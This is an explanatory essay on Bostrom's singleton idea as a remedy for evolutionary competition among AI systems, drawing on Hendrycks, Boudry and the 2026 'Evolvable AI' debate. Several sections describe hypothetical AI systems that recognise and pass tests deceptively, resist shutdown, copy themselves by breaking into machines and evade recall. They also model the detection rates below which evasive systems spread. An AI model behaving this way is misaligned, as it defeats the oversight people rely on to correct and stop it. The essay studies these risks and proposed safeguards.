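# A singleton as a remedy for evolutionary competition among AI systems

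## What a singleton is and what it is meant to stop

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in the late 1990s, borrowing it from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. The agency might be a world government, a dominant artificial intelligence (AI) or even a body of rules that everyone enforces on everyone else. Bostrom has used the concept to discuss arms races and the settlement of space, but the hardest problem he has applied it to is evolutionary competition. If minds that can copy themselves compete without central control, the kinds that spread fastest may displace everything people value, and he argued that only a singleton could prevent this.

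### Definition and origin

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. These powers need only cover what is within its reach. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies could challenge it, but many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

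Bostrom took some years to settle on a definition. In a mailing-list post of 8 September 1998 he defined a singleton as a power that faces no external competition and whose only constraints are physical nature and its own standards. He pointed out in the same post that such a power could keep a "tooth-and-claw ecology" inside itself if it wanted to. In a post of 22 November 1998 he was still looking for a really good definition, though he was sure that the idea did not imply a single mind and that it left open which goals the singleton would have. The 2005 definition adds control over internal threats and over the domain at large. The evolutionary argument depends on those additions, because a world with no external rivals can still be full of internal competitors. Selection among the agents, copies or offices inside a singleton (internal selection) does not end merely because the singleton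 exists.

### Forms a singleton could take

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, whose inhabitants or their elected representatives decide its goals, or a world dictatorship, whose ruler decides them. A superintelligent machine, an AI far better than people at practically every intellectual task, would qualify if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. So would an "upload", a human mind running on a computer, that had enhanced itself to the point of world domination. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) adds a stable alliance of leading powers. He imagines members who can verifiably and permanently commit themselves to the alliance, perhaps by letting others scan their minds, because without such commitments it could break up into rival powers again.

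A singleton can also exist without a ruler. If all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count the values and their holders together as one agency, using the word in a deliberately broad sense. The common goal has to concern the state of the world rather than the holder's own position in it, because people who all valued their own victory above all else would still fight each other.

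The other is a self-enforcing moral code that tells its followers to give preferential treatment to fellow followers. Once enough agents comply and can check on one another well enough, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code may become universal. Bostrom adds that the code must be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, so universal good manners would not be enough.

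A world government is one of many types of singleton, but a world assembly that could neither collect taxes nor put down a revolt would not qualify, even if every country belonged to it. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain from acting together but no party has sufficient reason to go first.

A singleton also does not have to make its subjects alike. Like a liberal democratic state, it could contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing their own goals. It could be a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. In Bostrom's most minimal example, from a post of 29 November 1998, the singleton governs a society of uploads by making it physically impossible for them to injure each other, steal, or forcibly prevent others from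 entering communities of their choice. He warns against assuming that every singleton would have the vices of a large bureaucracy, though he grants that some would.

### What natural selection requires

A population changes by natural selection when its members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how much they spread because of those traits. The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated these three conditions, which do not require genes or living tissue. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating selection as a kind of algorithm that runs in any material where the conditions hold. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development in a competitive economy will meet all three.

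Models from different companies clearly differ, and anyone who fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on new data, adds another variant. Slides by Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, list reasons to expect this variety to last: many parties want their own models, specialised systems tend to come before general ones, and a group of different models has no single point of failure. Selection cannot act among identical copies of one model until something makes them differ, and Bostrom thought that error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfectly faithful. He still expected new variants to arise through learning, enhancement and the recombination of parts from different minds.

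AI systems can inherit traits when people copy a downloaded model, modify it, or train a new one from scratch using a successful architecture and dataset. One AI can also learn by imitating another. In Hendrycks's slides, heredity requires only that successive versions resemble each other more than they would by chance.

Differential spread occurs when a model runs in more copies, or leaves more fine-tuned descendants, because of its own traits, such as writing better code or costing less to run. If a model spreads only because its maker spent more on advertising, the trait that caused the spread belongs to the firm.

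Firms and states can meet the conditions too. Firms differ in how much work they hand to AI systems and how much they spend on precautions. Their habits persist in their software, contracts and staff, and competitors copy profitable practices. Profitable firms buy more computing power while others shrink. States differ in how strictly they regulate AI and how readily they arm themselves with it, and they inherit institutions from their own past and borrow laws from their neighbours. Bostrom's notion of reproductive success explicitly includes the spread of forms of organisation. The conditions fit less closely at this level, though. There are only a couple of hundred states, they rarely disappear, and they choose what to imitate, so policy and luck account for much of what happens to them.

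When the three conditions are met, selection takes place, but which traits win depends on the fitness function. Fitness is only the speed at which a type spreads or gains resources relative to others, and the fitness function is the rule, set by nature, markets or law, that determines which traits increase it. Bostrom is concerned for what he calls eudaemonic agents, which keep consciousness and activities valued for their own sake, such as play, friendship or music, even where these make them less efficient. In one of his scenarios, uploads outsource so many of their mental functions that no conscious being remains to enjoy the resulting wealth. In another, the survivors are conscious but do nothing except work.

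An example with invented numbers shows how small an advantage can be enough for one group to overtake another. Suppose eudaemonic agents increase by 1 per cent a month and their single-minded rivals by 2 per cent, and the rivals start as 1 agent in 100. The ratio of rivals to eudaemonic agents grows each month by a factor of 1.02/1.01, so the two groups are equal after ln 99 / ln(1.02/1.01), or about 466 months, a little under 39 years. If the same rates apply per day, the rivals catch up in about 15 months. The daily rates are closer to the case Bostrom (2002) had in mind in *Existential Risks*, where he observed that machine intelligences could reproduce almost instantly if resources allow. They might also foresee which traits would lose and drop them in advance.

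Over those 466 periods the eudaemonic agents grow about a hundredfold. Their share shrinks, but they keep everything they own. Bostrom distinguishes this relative decline from extinction, which he expects where property rights are weak and rivals can take what the eudaemonic agents have. He considers relative decline a disaster too, because the rivals use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. A singleton would have to do more than keep the peace to change the growth rates. The lean singleton of the November 1998 post would only guard against theft.

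### Breeders and ecosystems

AI systems could evolve with or without people controlling selection. In the breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, as dog breeders do. For example, a laboratory might train several candidate models, keep those that pass its tests and delete the rest. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. AI systems might survive there for as long as they could copy themselves from server to server and pay for their own computing.

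The distinction matters because the two processes may reward opposite traits. A breeder can select for obedience, but an ecosystem favors obedience to people only if it helps a system spread. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that even a ruthless market need not produce selfish AI systems if people plan the selection, but that superintelligent systems that reproduced without human supervision could pose a grave danger to human societies.

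Real cases can fall between the two, because control over copying and control over the criteria don't always go together. A company that keeps a model on its own servers decides how many copies run, but no one decides which traits the market as a whole will reward. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it gives up control over copying, although each person who fine-tunes a copy still has some purpose in mind. Each buyer and developer in the market acts as a small breeder, and much of the disagreement between Hendrycks and his critics is about whether the market as a whole is more like a breeder or an ecosystem.

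Bostrom's remedy is a singleton that would shape the pressures under which agents multiply throughout the world, though it need not control the creation of each new agent. *Existential Risks* describes this as replacing natural evolution with "directed evolution".

### The proposal

In the 2004 chapter, Bostrom sees no strong reason to expect either that unguided evolution among technologically advanced minds will preserve what people value or that it will not. If it will not, the remaining option is to change the fitness function, since preventing every dangerous variant from arising is hopeless. This could be done, for example, by taxing the types that crowd out eudaemonic agents and subsidising the eudaemonic ones. In a multipolar world, which has two or more top-level powers (states, firms, alliances or AIs that answer to no higher authority), a power that did this alone would fall behind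 the others. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could carry the policy through, since it would have no outside competitors to overtake it.

Bostrom circulated a draft of the chapter in May 2001 and published it in 2004. In the meantime, *Existential Risks* included an eleven-step outline of the argument in an appendix. The note that defines the singleton dates from 2005 and appeared in a journal in 2006. The outline says that a singleton "may be" the only way to make directed evolution work, while the chapter, in its later revised text, makes the stronger claim that only a singleton could control evolution. Even in the chapter, the whole argument depends on the supposition that the default course is bad, which Bostrom does not assert.

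The chapter is mostly about human beings who upload and enhance themselves. Applying the argument to AI systems raises the question of what the remedy should protect. Bostrom sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon, and a world of happy, conscious machines would not be the catastrophe he describes. Hendrycks's title names humans as the losers. A singleton meant to protect biological people would write different rules from one meant to protect worthwhile experience wherever it occurs.

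### Three separate claims

Three claims about a singleton each need their own evidence: that one will form, that it could stop selection, and that it would be good to have one.

Bostrom calls the first of these the singleton hypothesis, which holds that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. In 2005 he thought it more likely true than not. The "singleton thesis" of 1998 was bolder, predicting a permanent singleton in the "non-distant future". His main evidence is the long growth of human organisation from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. He adds that better surveillance and lie detection could help a singleton to form, and that widespread cryptography could hinder the more centralised kinds. The historical trend is weak support. Bostrom opens the 2004 chapter by warning that past evolutionary progress may have been luck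 and may not continue, and the same caution applies to a trend towards political union. He does make the extrapolation conditional, saying that a singleton is the trend's logical end if the trend continues.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, claims only that a singleton could stop selection, since it could control even the direction of evolution. Whether it would do so depends on its goals. A conqueror might unite the world and let the agents inside it compete as fiercely as before.

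Bostrom allows that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. A dictatorship might halt the selection he fears but be dreadful in every other way, and with no rival state to overtake it or take in its refugees, the whole civilisation would fail with it. A well-governed singleton might be worth having to prevent arms races even if selection among AI systems turned out to be harmless. In the 2004 chapter, he treats the choice of policies now as a separate question, because steps towards a singleton might raise the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime.

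The case for a singleton depends first on whether selection among AI systems would do great harm. If it would, the next question is whether the remedy must cover the whole world, or whether a single state or group of firms could protect what it values at home. The remaining questions matter only if worldwide control is necessary. They begin with how a singleton could form, whether by agreement or through one project's decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world if it chooses), and what the race to form one would do to the contestants. Next are what rules the singleton would have to set, including rules for its own copies and offices, and whether its rulers and aims would stay the same for long enough. Then there is the question of how it could go wrong and whether anyone would notice in time. Even a singleton that passes all these tests could be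 worse than an arrangement that stops short of one, so the last step is to compare it with those alternatives.

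## Judging whether selection among AI systems needs stopping

Selection among AI systems needs stopping only if it would destroy something people value and they could not correct the damage as it happened. Bostrom describes what might be lost but sees no strong reason to expect that loss. Hendrycks tries to give one. In 2026 biologists and philosophers argued over how close the danger is.

### What could be lost

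Bostrom describes the loss in two scenarios, one of which begins with uploads that make many copies of themselves. Researchers learn to isolate single mental abilities, such as arithmetic or language, and to connect those of one mind to those of another. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, and the standard spreads. An upload then has less and less reason to keep its own abilities. It can rent arithmetic from a specialist firm, hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually hand its personal decisions to an executive module that scans its goals and manages its assets. Uploads that still prefer to do these things themselves, as some people prefer to knit their own cardigans, are outcompeted. The result may be a rich, complex economy in which nobody is conscious.

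Companies could follow the same path with AI services in place of modules, replacing one department after another until no people work there. Bostrom notes that people generally value corporations and states only for what they do for the people in them. On that view, a corporation with no people in it, serving customers that also have no people in them, would have no value.

The scenario depends on whether mental modules are interchangeable, which is still an open engineering question. If a mathematics module works well only with a language module tailored to it, the most efficient unit may be about the size of a human mind, and outsourcing would stop there. Bostrom grants this possibility but replies that human-type minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, and that free copying and fast links between modules could make a different design more efficient. He also supposes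 that the modular economy could lack consciousness, so a reader who thinks that any sufficiently complex information processing is conscious will find the scenario less frightening.

In the other scenario everyone stays conscious but does nothing for its own sake. People enjoy humour, sport and friendship because the dispositions behind them helped their ancestors to reproduce. Bostrom sees no reason to be confident that such activities will remain adaptive. Fitness might one day require constant repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some output measure.

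Bostrom thinks that the record of billions of years of competition, which has produced minds, music and rising incomes, is weak evidence that further competition would go well. Observers exist only on planets where evolution went well, so they would find a record of success even if success were very rare. Incomes have risen recently because the economy has grown faster than the population, since couples want few children and a child takes about fifteen years to mature. Software has neither limitation. A copy is mature at once, and a population of copies could double in days. If nobody restricted copying, the average income would fall until it barely covered the cost of running a mind. Expansion into space would not help for long, because even at the speed of light the resources within reach grow only polynomially, while the number of copies can grow exponentially.

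Art and play might survive as signals. A peacock's tail is useful to him because only a healthy bird can grow one, and a poem might advertise a good mind in the same way. Bostrom gives several reasons for doubt. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads would not reproduce sexually. Auditors could inspect a mind directly and certify its qualities with fewer resources. Some extravagant signals also have no value in themselves, such as the destruction of property at the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl. He does not claim to have ruled out the survival of art and play.

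Bostrom counts the relative decline of eudaemonic agents as a disaster, as well as their extinction, because of what the lost resources could have supported. Extinction is the clearer harm, since agents whose share of resources falls can still become richer. Suppose eudaemonic agents own half of 100 units of resources today and a tenth of 10,000 units later. Their share has fallen by four fifths, but their holdings have risen from 50 units to 1,000. Bostrom accepts that efficient but mindless agents, such as property-owning robots, could benefit everyone else in this way. To judge whether harm is under way, one would therefore need to know what the resources would otherwise have supported, not just that AI systems control more of the economy each year.

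Eudaemonic agents might also survive a war with non-eudaemonic ones. Alliances would probably include both kinds, and some eudaemonic agents might negotiate a place in the winning coalition before the war ends. But Bostrom does not trust an unregulated market to protect them in the meantime. Stronger rivals might rob them, either openly or by lobbying for favourable laws, and their own values could drift over the generations. There is also a free-rider problem. If a million people would each like worthwhile lives to exist in the distant future, each can leave the expense to the others.

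### Why selection might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks argues from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He calls behaviour selfish when it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. The lancet liver fluke is selfish in this sense when it drives an infected ant up a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both.

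Since he expects AI development to meet the three conditions for selection, he next considers how strong that selection would be. Competition pushes firms and armed forces to hand over decisions to AI systems. A company checks its system's work closely at first. After months without a correction, it drops the checks to save money, and later it replaces detailed instructions with open-ended ones, such as finding new ways to make money. To carry these out, the system needs a bank account and perhaps the power to hire and fire people. Companies that won't delegate this much lose business to those that will.

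Some of the systems will operate under weaker constraints than others. A system that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid being caught. The two may behave identically on most days, but the second does better whenever breaking the law is profitable. Systems that are hard to switch off also last longer. An operator who can remove one product in an afternoon, but would have to rebuild half the business to remove another, is more likely to still have the second in five years. And because people reward answers they believe are right, a system can gain by appearing useful, whether or not it is.

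Hendrycks then asks whether the mechanisms that make people and animals cooperate would protect humans. He expects most of them to fail:

- Reciprocity works only while humans have something to offer in return, and a far more capable system might gain little from them.
- Kin selection favours help to relatives when the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost to the helper. AI systems are close kin to one another and not to humans.
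- Group selection favours groups that cooperate internally, but a group of AI systems might do better without human members.
- Moral reasoning would help only if there are moral truths that reason can find, if those truths are good for humans, and if systems that know them also act on them.

Testing would not remove the selfish systems either, if they behave well only under observation. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the engine ran. A capable AI system could do the same, and testing would then favour systems that are good at recognising tests.

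Hendrycks calls the last step fitness convergence. Suppose some systems can edit their own values. A system that cares about anything besides spreading, such as beauty or its users, will spend resources on it and fall behind a rival that values only its own fitness. Over time, the influential systems converge on fitness as their only goal. This would be worse than Bostrom's world of constant work if the survivors were not even conscious.

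The early steps of the argument are more convincing than the late ones. Hendrycks points out that developers gave up programs with rules that people could inspect, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, for neural networks that perform better and are much harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will trade control for performance, but it doesn't show that disobedience has ever made a system spread. Fitness convergence also requires competition so severe that a system can't survive if it devotes even a few resources to values other than fitness. A system with a secure monopoly could pursue such values and survive.

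Hendrycks says the remaining question is how intense selection will be, and he expects high intensity if systems adapt quickly, differ widely and compete hard. His proposals for reducing it include safety research and an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems that would restrain selfish ones.

### Domesticated or feral

People made dogs friendly by deciding which ones would breed. Hendrycks's list of cooperative mechanisms gives little room to this kind of selection, and the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich build their reply on it. In *The Selfish Machine*, they accept that AI development satisfies the minimal definition of natural selection, but they deny that much about the outcome follows from this alone. They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how faithfully traits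 pass from parent to offspring. Boudry and Friederich argue that an evolutionary process is further from the standard Darwinian case the more that intelligent agents direct it from above. Developers can foresee problems and select for docility.

In an essay in Quillette, Boudry takes the Darwinian worry seriously because natural selection has a proven record of producing selfish creatures. He thinks the worry is better founded than the more popular argument from instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to preserve itself and seek power. In his view, the danger depends on who controls the systems' reproduction.

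Hendrycks anticipated part of this, warning that developers who breed unselfish systems may lose to others who don't, and that once people depend on a system it may be too late to breed a better one. Much then depends on what buyers want. The market will tend to remove an AI that cheats its owner, if the owner notices, but buyers may want an AI that cheats other people on their behalf. So domestication could produce systems that are loyal to their users and harmful to everyone else. This is a serious problem but a more familiar one, since the law can hold an owner responsible.

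The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who drew the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, doubt that breeding will remain safe. Their paper *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 20 April 2026, discusses systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution.

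*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives their main objection to the comparison with livestock. Farmers selected cattle for traits, such as milk yield, that didn't affect the farmers' ability to control breeding. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which a system would need to deceive its breeders. Breeding made animals easier to control over thousands of years, but on this argument it could make AI harder to control within a few years.

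They add that in biology, imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever helps an organism escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The organism need not be clever, since the rabies virus has no brain but can manipulate mammals. AI lineages could also change faster than living ones, because they can pass on what they learn and improve themselves by design. According to the technology site Stuff, they also suggest in the paper that a language model might work out which functions it lacks for copying itself, then find and incorporate the code, much as bacteria take up genes from their neighbours. The three accept, according to the same report, that catastrophe is less likely while people keep the kind of control that breeders have.

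Boudry answered in a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a high-level threat, but thought that the three had overstated how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*. Their best argument is that breeders of complex systems can judge them only by their behaviour, and behavioural tests are poor at finding rare disasters, even if no system ever tries to deceive anyone. For example, if a hypothetical system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, which would mean some 300 failures in a million uses.

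Müller and colleagues also argue that deception gives a system leverage over people, whether the deception evolved or, as Boudry suggests, came from training. A system could use that leverage to gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other machines, though they concede that evolution did not produce this behaviour.

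Their appeal to precaution is weaker. They quote the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, and conclude that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. But the declaration covers only cost-effective measures, which could easily include record-keeping and limits on self-copying. A singleton is harder to justify on this basis. Bostrom's own worst case for it is a permanent, worldwide tyranny, so a rule based only on worst cases would count against creating a singleton as well as against letting selection continue.

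In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the complexity scientist Francis Heylighen (2026) doubts that present AI systems have the motives that the frightening scenarios require. Living things must constantly maintain themselves or die, he argues, and natural selection gave them internal drives that act in its place, such as the taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison kills it. Language models produce outputs for others and take their goals from users' prompts, so he sees no source of a drive for self-preservation or dominance. This is a reasonable argument about where current models start, but a weaker one about how their successors would evolve, because on Heylighen's own account selection produced the drives in organisms. If AI systems began to reproduce and die according to how well they maintained themselves, the same process could give them similar drives.

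*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a 2022 essay, sets a stricter condition, that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human intervention. Spreading does not require this much independence. Viruses rely on their hosts' cells to copy them, and farmers have spread wheat over much of the world by sowing it. The better test for loss of control is whether people could stop the copying if they decided to.

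### How fast a small advantage spreads

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in 2023 that people who warn of existential risk from AI have no formal model that others could examine and test, as there are for epidemics and the climate. For selection there is a standard one. The replicator equation describes how the shares of competing types change:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − φ), where φ = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + …

Here xᵢ is the share of type i in the population, fᵢ is its fitness and φ is the average fitness of all types. A type gains share when it is fitter than the average and loses share when it is less fit.

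With two types and separate generations, an advantage s multiplies the ratio of the fitter type to the other by 1 + s in each generation, as in the earlier example of eudaemonic agents and their rivals. For the fitter type to grow from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, this ratio must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. That takes ln 9,801 / ln(1 + s) generations. The table applies this formula to invented advantages and generation lengths.

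| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 99% | If a generation is a day | If it is a week | If it is four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 924 | 2.5 years | 17.7 years | 308 years |
| 5% | about 188 | 6 months | 3.6 years | 63 years |

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a generation. If the only generations were new models trained from scratch every four months, an advantage of 1 per cent would take centuries to matter, and society would change beyond recognition first. The same advantage would matter much sooner among agents that rewrite their own instructions and launch new copies every day. Larger advantages need fewer generations, and one of 50 per cent needs 23.

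Much of the process is also hard to see. With a 1 per cent advantage, a type that starts as one agent in 10,000 needs about 464 generations to reach 1 per cent of the population and about 241 more to reach 10 per cent. By a classic approximation in population genetics, a single new copy with that advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of establishing a lasting line, and otherwise dies out by chance.

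This answers Cowen only in part. The equation gives the speed of change once the fitnesses are known, but nobody has measured s, the advantage that selfishness gives an AI system. It could be negative if buyers and developers remove selfish systems more often than others, and the same equation would then have docile systems take over. Hendrycks and Boudry could both accept the model and still disagree about the sign of s. The advantage may also change as a type spreads. Cheats often do well among the honest and badly among other cheats, so the population can settle at a mixture.

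The model does help with the claim that imperfect control favours systems that escape it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that selfish systems have a 5 per cent advantage and that inspectors find and delete half of them in every generation. The ratio of selfish to docile systems then nearly halves each generation, because it changes by a factor of 1.05 × 0.5. Suppose a selfish variant then arises that inspectors catch only a quarter of the time. It multiplies 1.5 times as fast as other selfish systems, as Müller and colleagues would predict, but its ratio to the docile systems still falls, by a factor of 1.05 × 0.75, or about 0.79, each generation. A selfish type gains on the docile systems only if inspectors catch fewer than about 4.8 per cent of its members.

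A detection rate that starts at one half would have to halve four times to get there. Whether that happens depends on how often such variants arise and whether the line dies out first. Biologists call a population's escape from extinction by this route evolutionary rescue. Control therefore need not be perfect to work, although the HUN-REN release calls for absolute and complete human control over AI reproduction. But it has to improve faster than the evaders do. A stock of selfish systems that inspectors never see could supply new variants indefinitely, and a high detection rate elsewhere would then help little.

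### Signs that control has been lost

A warning about evolvable AI is difficult to act on until someone says what would count as evolution getting out of hand. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published on 10 July, make this complaint about the original paper. They want regulators to ask whether the whole system around a model contains a working evolutionary loop, and they list five properties to assess:

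1. The system can replicate or start new instances by itself.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools, code or policies persist and pass to later versions.
3. It has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting its instructions, fine-tuning or merging models.
4. Something selects among the variants, whether benchmark scores, market performance or success at evasion.
5. It can act on its environment through browsers, cloud accounts, robots or the procedures of institutions.

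They point to work on an agent that revised its own prompt, skills, memory and subordinate agents during a single continuous run. To track such changes, they propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records showing which version descends from which. They would also allow a system's release only if it cannot acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision, its developers can revoke each variant, and shutdown tests succeed under unfamiliar conditions.

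These rules are useful, but most are prohibitions. Rana and Singh do not say how much persistence or how strong a selection pressure is too much. A system could also have all five properties in a sealed laboratory while its breeders remained in full control. The list identifies systems that could evolve, but a regulator also needs a way to tell whether people still decide which ones survive.

The clearest sign that selection needs stopping would be a failed recall, in which a developer revokes a variant but its copies keep running and making more copies. People would then no longer control its reproduction. Several generations of descendants on machines whose owners never agreed to host them form a population, whereas one escaped copy that soon stops is an accident. It would be worse if the copies earned or stole enough to pay for their own computing, because cutting off the developer's account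 would not stop them.

A second sign would appear in the lineage records: traits that people try to remove keep spreading because they help their carriers to leave descendants. A rise in deception is not enough to show this, since training could produce it afresh in each new model, as Boudry suspects. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general description of evolution, can separate the two causes:

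Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The trait, such as how often a version deceives its testers, is measured by z. A version's number of descendants is w, a bar marks an average, and Δz is the difference in z between a version and its descendants. The first term is the part of the change that comes from some versions leaving more descendants than others. The second is the part that arises between parent and offspring, for example through retraining. If the second term accounts for the increase, developers should change how they train. If the first term stayed positive while developers were deleting every deceptive version they found, something other than their criteria would be determining which versions spread.

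Inspectors could also check whether AI systems are becoming resistant to a test. If the test catches fewer systems each year, the systems may have become safer or better at evading it. The test has been selecting for evasion if independent checshow that the harmful behaviour is as common as before, and the systems that pass descend mainly from earlier harmful ones that the test missed. Hospitals track antibiotic resistance similarly, by checking whether the same drug still kills later samples of the same bacterial species.

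People could lose control less noticeably in a market where they still do all the copying. An operator may want to withdraw a system and find that the business cannot run without it. Regulators could track how many operators carry out a decision to withdraw a system, how long they take, and whether they later reinstall it or a close descendant. Repeated failures to withdraw systems would support Hendrycks's worry about dependence, even if no AI had ever copied itself.

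The evidence that Müller and colleagues cite shows that systems can copy themselves, which is one ingredient of an ecosystem scenario, but it includes no line that kept reproducing and adapting despite human efforts to stop it. That favours Boudry on how close the danger is. But waiting for a clear case could leave too little time to respond. In the model, a type with daily generations and a 5 per cent advantage grows from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about six months, and governments have rarely agreed on a treaty that quickly. The records and recall tests would therefore have to be in place well before anyone knew they were necessary.

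## Testing the claim that only worldwide control would work

If selection among AI systems needs to be stopped, a country could try to stop it at home by taxing or banning the systems that crowd out what its people value, and let other countries do as they like. Bostrom thinks this would fail however good the country's laws were. If he is wrong, people can protect what they value without uniting the world, and most of the evolutionary case for a singleton disappears.

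### The argument in steps

Bostrom makes the argument in a single paragraph of the 2004 chapter. It has four steps:

1. Protecting valued traits costs a power some of its productivity.
2. A power that pays this cost grows more slowly than a rival that does not.
3. Selection therefore reappears one level up, among the powers themselves. Those that maximise output outgrow those that protect eudaemonic life, which become marginal, die out or drop the policy to keep pace.
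4. Only a power without rivals escapes this, so only a singleton can protect valued traits for good.

The argument assumes that at least one rival power will refuse the burden of controlling evolutionary competition. If every power bore the same burden, none would gain an advantage over the others.

Bostrom adds that the damage could come long before any power is overtaken. A government that expects to lose may cut back its eudaemonic policies at once, so that effects that selection would take decades to produce appear almost immediately. But a government with that much foresight could also seek a bargain with its rival while the two are still equals, or postpone spending on what it values until the race is over.

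### Two blocs

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the third step. Two blocs start equal in size. One grows by 20 per cent a year, and the other by 16 per cent because it protects valued traits. The real gap would depend on the rules the second bloc chose. The ratio of the first bloc's size to the second's grows each year by a factor of 1.20/1.16, or about 1.034. The second bloc falls to 10 per cent of the total when the ratio reaches 9, which takes ln 9 / ln(1.20/1.16), or about 65 years. It falls to 1 per cent when the ratio reaches 99, after about 136 years.

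The table repeats the calculation for slower and faster growth. In every row the protecting bloc gives up a fifth of its growth rate.

| Yearly growth of the two blocs | Years until the second has 10% | Years until it has 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 4% | 230 | 480 |
| 20% and 16% | 65 | 136 |
| 40% and 32% | 37 | 78 |
| 100% and 80% | 21 | 44 |

Faster growth shortens the decline only if protection also takes more percentage points off growth. If the loss stayed at four points, a bloc growing at 96 per cent a year against a rival's 100 would take about 109 years for its share to fall to a tenth. A growing loss seems more likely where protection means keeping people in work that software does better, since software's lead would widen as it improved. If 20 and 16 per cent were monthly rates, as they might be in an economy of minds that copy themselves, the decline would take five and a half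 years instead of 65.

The slower bloc does not become poor, since it grows more than 15,000-fold in 65 years at 16 per cent a year. Such growth could not last. Guive Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that if there is any limit to the wealth a fixed stock of resources can yield, growth in income per person must end some day. Such a limit would also cap the slower bloc's relative loss. It would end with about 20 per cent of the total if the two economies together could grow a thousandfold before they stopped, and about 6 per cent if they could grow a millionfold.

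Whether the second bloc has lost anything important then depends on what the rival can do with its greater size and on how much of the world, or of space, was unowned at the start.

### Does protection have to slow growth?

Some protective policies may bring enough economic benefit to cover their costs. For instance, a ban on AI systems that defraud their users could make people more willing to trade. Bostrom's argument is about the other policies, which preserve a less productive kind of agent because people value it.

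A faster-growing bloc may not pull ahead for ever, since the slower one can copy its inventions. Bostrom himself mentions, as a benefit of a divided world, that technologies developed elsewhere may eventually reach a stagnant state. If copying kept the slower bloc five years behind a rival that grows at 20 per cent a year, it would hold a steady 29 per cent of their combined total. This is an optimistic case, because copying supplies knowledge but not power stations or computer chips, and the faster bloc would try to keep its best methods secret if it saw itself as a competitor.

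A deeper objection is that patient agents can put off pursuing their other values until doing so no longer puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012 about the settlement of space. Two civilisations might begin to spread through an empty universe at about the same time, one wanting to fill it with people leading happy, interesting lives and the other wanting only to spread. The first could behave just like the second until it had claimed the most distant galaxies within reach, and only then turn its resources to the lives it values.

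In the meantime, it only has to carry a set of instructions. Probes that can navigate between galaxies and build copies of themselves would need an enormous amount of information anyway, and an extra directive about what to do at the end would add very little. If the directive slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after a journey of 10 billion light years. Chance delays on the way would matter far more. In the example of the two blocs, losing a hundredth of a percentage point of growth instead of four points would delay the second bloc's fall to 10 per cent by some 26,000 years.

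Shulman's argument depends on the competition to colonize space having an end. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, which limits how much selection can favor faster colonizers. In an endless universe, even a tiny difference in speed would eventually be decisive. The argument also depends on an AI system's goal staying the same as the system spreads, and digital error correction would help preserve it.

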